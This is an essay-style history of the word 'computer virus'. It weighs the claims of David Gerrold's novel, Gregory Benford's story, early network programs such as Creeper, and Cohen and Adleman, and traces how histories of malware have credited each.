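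The OED's first citation for the computer sense is Gerrold's novel. Wilton (2023), also in *Antedating of "Computer Virus"*, noted that the same objection applies here, because Gerrold's VIRUS is also a program's title rather than a generic noun. The novel gives the dictionary's choice a little support, since Gerrold's character explains what the word means and says that VIRUS gives the next computer "a VIRUS program of its own", which is at least partly a generic use. Still, if Gerrold's program counts, it is hard to see why Benford's shouldn't get a bracketed citation. The full phrase "computer virus" has a separate entry, whose earliest citation was from 1984 until Fred Shapiro, another contributor to the list, found the phrase in the September 1973 article.

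Gerrold has a better claim to being the first to explain the analogy between biological viruses and programs that copy themselves. Prucher (2009), who edited the OED's science fiction project, credits him in *Nine words you might think came from science* as "apparently the first to make the verbal analogy". Benford clearly had the analogy in mind, since he paired a VIRUS with a VACCINE, but he left readers to work it out. *virus / viral* (2013), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins, goes too far in calling Gerrold's novel the first known reference to a computer virus. Advent of Computing's *Creeping Towards Viruses* (2019), the notes to a podcast on computer history, names "The Scarred Man" as the first, which is right as far as anyone knows.

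Real programs were also moving between computers before Gerrold's novel. In 1971 Bob Thomas, of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote a program called Creeper for the ARPANET. It would start printing a file on one computer, stop, and transfer itself and its data to another computer of the same kind. Then it carried on, displaying the message "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can!" His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that sometimes left copies behind. A second program, Reaper, searched the network for copies of Creeper and shut them down.

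Creeper and Reaper closely resemble Gerrold's programs. The first version of Creeper moved between computers without multiplying, as VIRUS did. A later version multiplied, and Reaper was used to find and delete it. But Thomas and Tomlinson were experimenting on computers set up to cooperate, and nobody was selling Reaper. Creeper was also technically closer to a worm than a virus.

Gerrold could have heard about Creeper while he was finishing the book. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tech-word origins*, Prucher says it is hard to tell whether Gerrold knew about such programs, but is fairly sure that the people who ran the first one didn't call it a virus. Creeper can't have been the source for Benford, since his story was already in print, or for Gerrold, if he really heard the joke in 1968.

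## How do histories of malware and computer security treat the passage?

Security specialists began citing Gerrold soon after the internet worm of 1988, usually as the first person to use the word "virus" for a program that infects computers. Some later writers credit Benford instead, but others still credit Gerrold. No known evidence shows that the passage influenced the people who named or wrote real viruses.

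### Two newspaper articles from 1973

Two newspaper articles from 1973, long before any history of malware, may be the earliest known responses to the passage. The *Morning News* used "virus" in the computer sense on June 20, and the *Shreveport Journal*, a Louisiana newspaper, used both "virus" and "computer virus" on September 18. O'Toole thinks Gerrold's story clearly inspired both articles, though he allows that the journalists may have heard about the story without reading it.

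One sentence in the *Shreveport Journal* describes a man who expects "to make a bundle out of the situation" by selling a vaccine that will cure the computer virus and keep the machines from getting it again.

Benford's story also has a paid cure, so it could explain most of that sentence. But his VACCINE gives no protection, whereas Gerrold's, as Spafford describes it, was meant to both cure and protect, like the one in the newspaper. Gerrold's book was also easier to find in 1973. It was a recent paperback and a finalist for that year's Hugo Award, while Benford's story had come out in a magazine three years earlier.

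The joke that Gerrold says he heard from a programmer in 1968 is harder to rule out. If it was still going around in 1973, a journalist could have heard it without reading the novel. The detail about protection doesn't count against the joke, because vaccines normally prevent disease. A detail found only in Gerrold, such as the DNA or the garbled copy, would be much better evidence for the novel, but O'Toole doesn't mention one.

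O'Toole's explanation is still the most likely. If it is wrong, the articles are no longer evidence that the passage was in print by 1973. The Wordorigins entry *virus / viral* provides some separate evidence for that date. It quotes the conversation, including the line about the science fiction writer, and cites the 1972 Ballantine paperback, although a later printing could carry the same date. The quotation also confirms that the colleague who explains VIRUS is Handley.

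### Why the 1988 worm raised the question

People disagreed about what to call the program that hit the internet in November 1988. Parikka recounts that the American television networks called it a virus. Spafford thought reporters were using the only term they knew, encouraged by computer managers who didn't know the difference. Others had a better reason to avoid "worm". They believed a destructive program must be something else, because the Xerox worms had done useful work.

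Spafford wanted specialists to settle on the term "worm", so in *The Internet Worm Incident* he defined both "worm" and "virus", crediting "worm" to John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) and "virus" to Gerrold. May recalled that people at the time were crediting Brunner with inspiring Robert Morris Jr., the student who wrote the Internet worm, while some cited *When HARLIE Was One*.

Spafford wrote that the first published use of "virus" for something that infects a computer was, "to my knowledge", in Gerrold's short stories about the G.O.D. machine. In his 1994 paper he dropped the qualification and called Gerrold the first, without offering new evidence. He may have been wrong about the stories, since O'Toole didn't find the word in either of the two he checked.

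Bellovin argued for Gerrold more forcefully. When Spafford posted a message in 1992 tracing worms to Brunner, Bellovin replied that if science fiction counted as a source, Gerrold had preceded Brunner by three years and had used the name VIRUS.

The two men disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Spafford had already credited Gerrold with "virus", and in his message he credited Brunner only with "worm". Bellovin saw no essential difference between the two kinds of program, so he wanted to credit one person with both. He was still arguing this in 2003, when a member of a network operators' mailing list credited Brunner and Bellovin corrected him using publication dates from the Library of Congress catalogue.

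Bellovin's argument works against Brunner but not against Benford, whom he didn't mention. Yet the lines he copied from the novel include Handley's remark that a science fiction writer had written a story about VIRUS. In March 1994, after Bellovin had reposted his argument to the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum on cryptography and privacy, May noticed the remark and wondered whether Gerrold meant Brunner or himself.

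That December, another member of the list objected to an article that credited Adleman with the term "computer virus", saying the term was probably Brunner's. Bostick answered that Benford had used the idea before Brunner. Neither mentioned Gerrold. Within nine months, the list had carried both the clue in Gerrold's novel and the name of the writer it probably referred to, but nobody in these messages connected them.

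### Accounts that leave Gerrold out

Many accounts begin with Cohen and Adleman instead. In 1997 four experts answered a reader's question in Scientific American's *When did the term 'computer virus' arise?* Three credited Cohen, Adleman or both. Rob Rosenberger, a consultant who ran a website on virus myths, said Cohen coined the term in his 1986 thesis. Steven White of IBM said Adleman pointed out the similarity to biological viruses in the early 1980s. Alex Haddox of the antivirus company Symantec credited both men and gave the date as 1983.

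None of the four mentioned Gerrold or Benford. Rosenberger said that two novels had helped to popularize self-copying programs: *The Shockwave Rider* and Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a student's program spreads across the country's computers and becomes conscious.

O'Reilly's *The Early History of Computer Viruses*, an extract from a malware textbook, gives a different origin. It describes Darwin, a game that three Bell Labs researchers invented around 1962. (One of them was Robert Morris Sr., whose son wrote the internet worm.) Players wrote programs, called organisms, that fought for control of an area of a computer's memory. The organisms could kill each other and copy themselves. According to a 1972 magazine article, one player "invented a virus—an unkillable organism" that was able to win.

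The article is the earliest publication the textbook's author had seen that uses "virus" in connection with self-copying software. Benford's story is older, and Gerrold's novel came out in the same year as the article. But the Darwin player may well have arrived at the word independently, since someone who already calls programs organisms could think of calling one a virus without having read a novel. This makes it harder to trace later uses of the word to Gerrold just because he used it earlier.

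### From "first" to "one of the first"

In June 1999 the journalist John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* that "worm" came from Brunner and "virus" from Gerrold, as Spafford had. Barrett (1999) posted Markoff's sentence, which gives the novel's title as "When Harley Was One", to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Twenty years later, Mullins replied on the same list with the page numbers of Benford's story.

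By then the story was much easier to find. Benford had included it in his collection *Worlds Vast and Various*, and he later republished it because people were asking him about "the story that first depicted computer viruses". He quoted a reviewer, Marc Goldstein, who had noted that it appeared 13 years before Cohen "officially" coined the phrase.

In his 2004 study, Parikka set out to show that the computer virus has a cultural history as well as a technical one. His section on 1970s science fiction begins with Gerrold, moves on to Brunner and Ryan, and leaves out Benford. He argues that the novels connected viruses with artificial intelligence, and that science fiction helps people get used to new technology by giving them images and fears to attach to it. Benford's story would be a useful addition, but the argument doesn't depend on Gerrold being first.

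More recent accounts often begin with Benford, as the podcast Advent of Computing did in 2019 and Tapiador did in his 2022 survey of malware in fiction. Tapiador discusses Gerrold second and calls his program very similar to Benford's. Kopriva (2024), in *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*, wrote that Benford's was "probably the first recorded use" of the word "virus" for a malicious program. The title refers to the 40 years since Cohen's 1984 paper and the 54 since Benford's story.

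*When I Use a Word . . . Viruses* (Aronson, 2021), a column for doctors, notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* cites Gerrold but that Benford was earlier. It also quotes a sentence, supposedly from "The Scarred Man", in which someone says "I had devised a 'virus'". In the story, however, Nigel introduces the name, and he is talking about Sapiro. The sentence sounds more like Benford's later recollections, so Aronson may have been quoting the story second-hand.

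Histories from the last two years still differ on whether Gerrold came first. The March 2025 version of the Wordorigins entry puts him first and doesn't mention Benford. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on the novel more cautiously credits it with "one of the first fictional representations of a computer virus" and adds that Benford came earlier. ACM Ubiquity's *virus extraordinary ordinary things*, an undated post on a computing society's blog, credits Gerrold with the first known use of the term.

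The older claim probably survives because it is easy to find and quote. Anyone who looks up the word in the OED sees Gerrold's name first. Gerrold also explains the comparison with biology in a few lines of dialogue, whereas a writer quoting Benford has to summarize much of his plot.

### Did the passage influence anyone?

There is good evidence that Brunner's novel influenced real programmers. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, is on the run from a government programme. To stop anyone listening in on calls to a telephone confession service, he writes a "tapeworm", a program that moves through the computer network. Later he releases another that publishes the government's secrets.

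John Shoch and Jon Hupp were looking for something to do with an experimental network at Xerox when one of them remembered Brunner's book. They named their programs worms because they saw a resemblance to his tapeworms, as they said in their 1982 paper. Their programs did very different work from Brunner's, however.

Nobody has found a comparable link from Gerrold to Cohen or Adleman. Cohen gave his account to Zandi (2014) for *Computer Virus*, an article for their university. Adleman was talking in class about a malicious program that someone had put on a shared computer at UCLA. Cohen suddenly realized that a program that copied itself into other programs would spread like a disease. He told Adleman, who suggested calling it a computer virus.

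In ESET's *Professor Len Adleman explains how he coined the term "computer virus"* (2017), Adleman said he was doing laboratory research on HIV at the time and reading a lot about molecular biology, so viruses were often on his mind. He began using the name at some point in his discussions with Cohen. He then mentioned it to Lee Dembart, a *Los Angeles Times* reporter, and believed Dembart's article made the term public.

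Adleman was recalling events from more than thirty years before and may have the timing slightly wrong. Scientists adopted the name HIV only in 1986, and Cohen's account suggests that Adleman thought of the term immediately. But neither man mentioned a novel. The ESET article says Adleman acknowledged that science fiction had used the term earlier, and gives the 1973 film *Westworld* as an example, not Gerrold's novel. Adleman has also said he learned only afterwards that a science fiction writer had used it, and called the writer "Greg Bender", presumably meaning Benford.

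Adleman could still have picked up the word indirectly and forgotten where. By 1983 it had appeared in popular fiction several times. The Wordorigins entry quotes a character in *The Shockwave Rider* who talks of giving a worm "a backup virus facility", and a June 1982 *X-Men* comic in which the heroes plan a "virus program" to erase themselves from federal records. Brunner and the comic's writer might have got the word from Gerrold, but neither is known to have said so. If Benford described his idea to Brunner in 1969, as File 770 quotes him saying, he may have indirectly influenced the Xerox worms.

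Protection software called Vaccine existed by 1988. In the *University Daily Kansan* that October, Katy Monk reported that a computer lab at the University of Kansas had installed a program called Vaccine to warn of attempted infections, after losing a day's work to a virus. The same month, *Preparing for the epidemic*, an article in the Christchurch *Press* in New Zealand, announced a commercial program called VaccineB. Trevor Turner wrote the program to check the files on MS-DOS computers for infection. Neither article traces the name to Gerrold, and no other known source does.

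A programmer in 1988 could have thought of the name "vaccine" without reading a novel, because it was an obvious name for the remedy once people were calling the problem a virus. Casilli (2010), in *A History of Virulence*, studied 654 newspaper and news agency reports from 1985 to 1991. He found that around 1988, when AIDS was constantly in the news, the language journalists used for computer crime changed from mostly military to mostly medical. Early protection programs had names such as Data Physician, AntiDote, Flushot and Panacea.

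The closest real counterpart to Gerrold's story may be the Brain virus of 1986. Two brothers in Pakistan wrote it, and it infected illegally copied disks. Parikka describes its message, which told users to beware of the virus and to "contact us for vaccination", and gave the brothers' contact details. Like Gerrold's inventor, the brothers offered a cure for the virus they had written. But nothing suggests that they had read the novel. They owned a software company that was losing money to illegal copying, which explains their interest in those disks.
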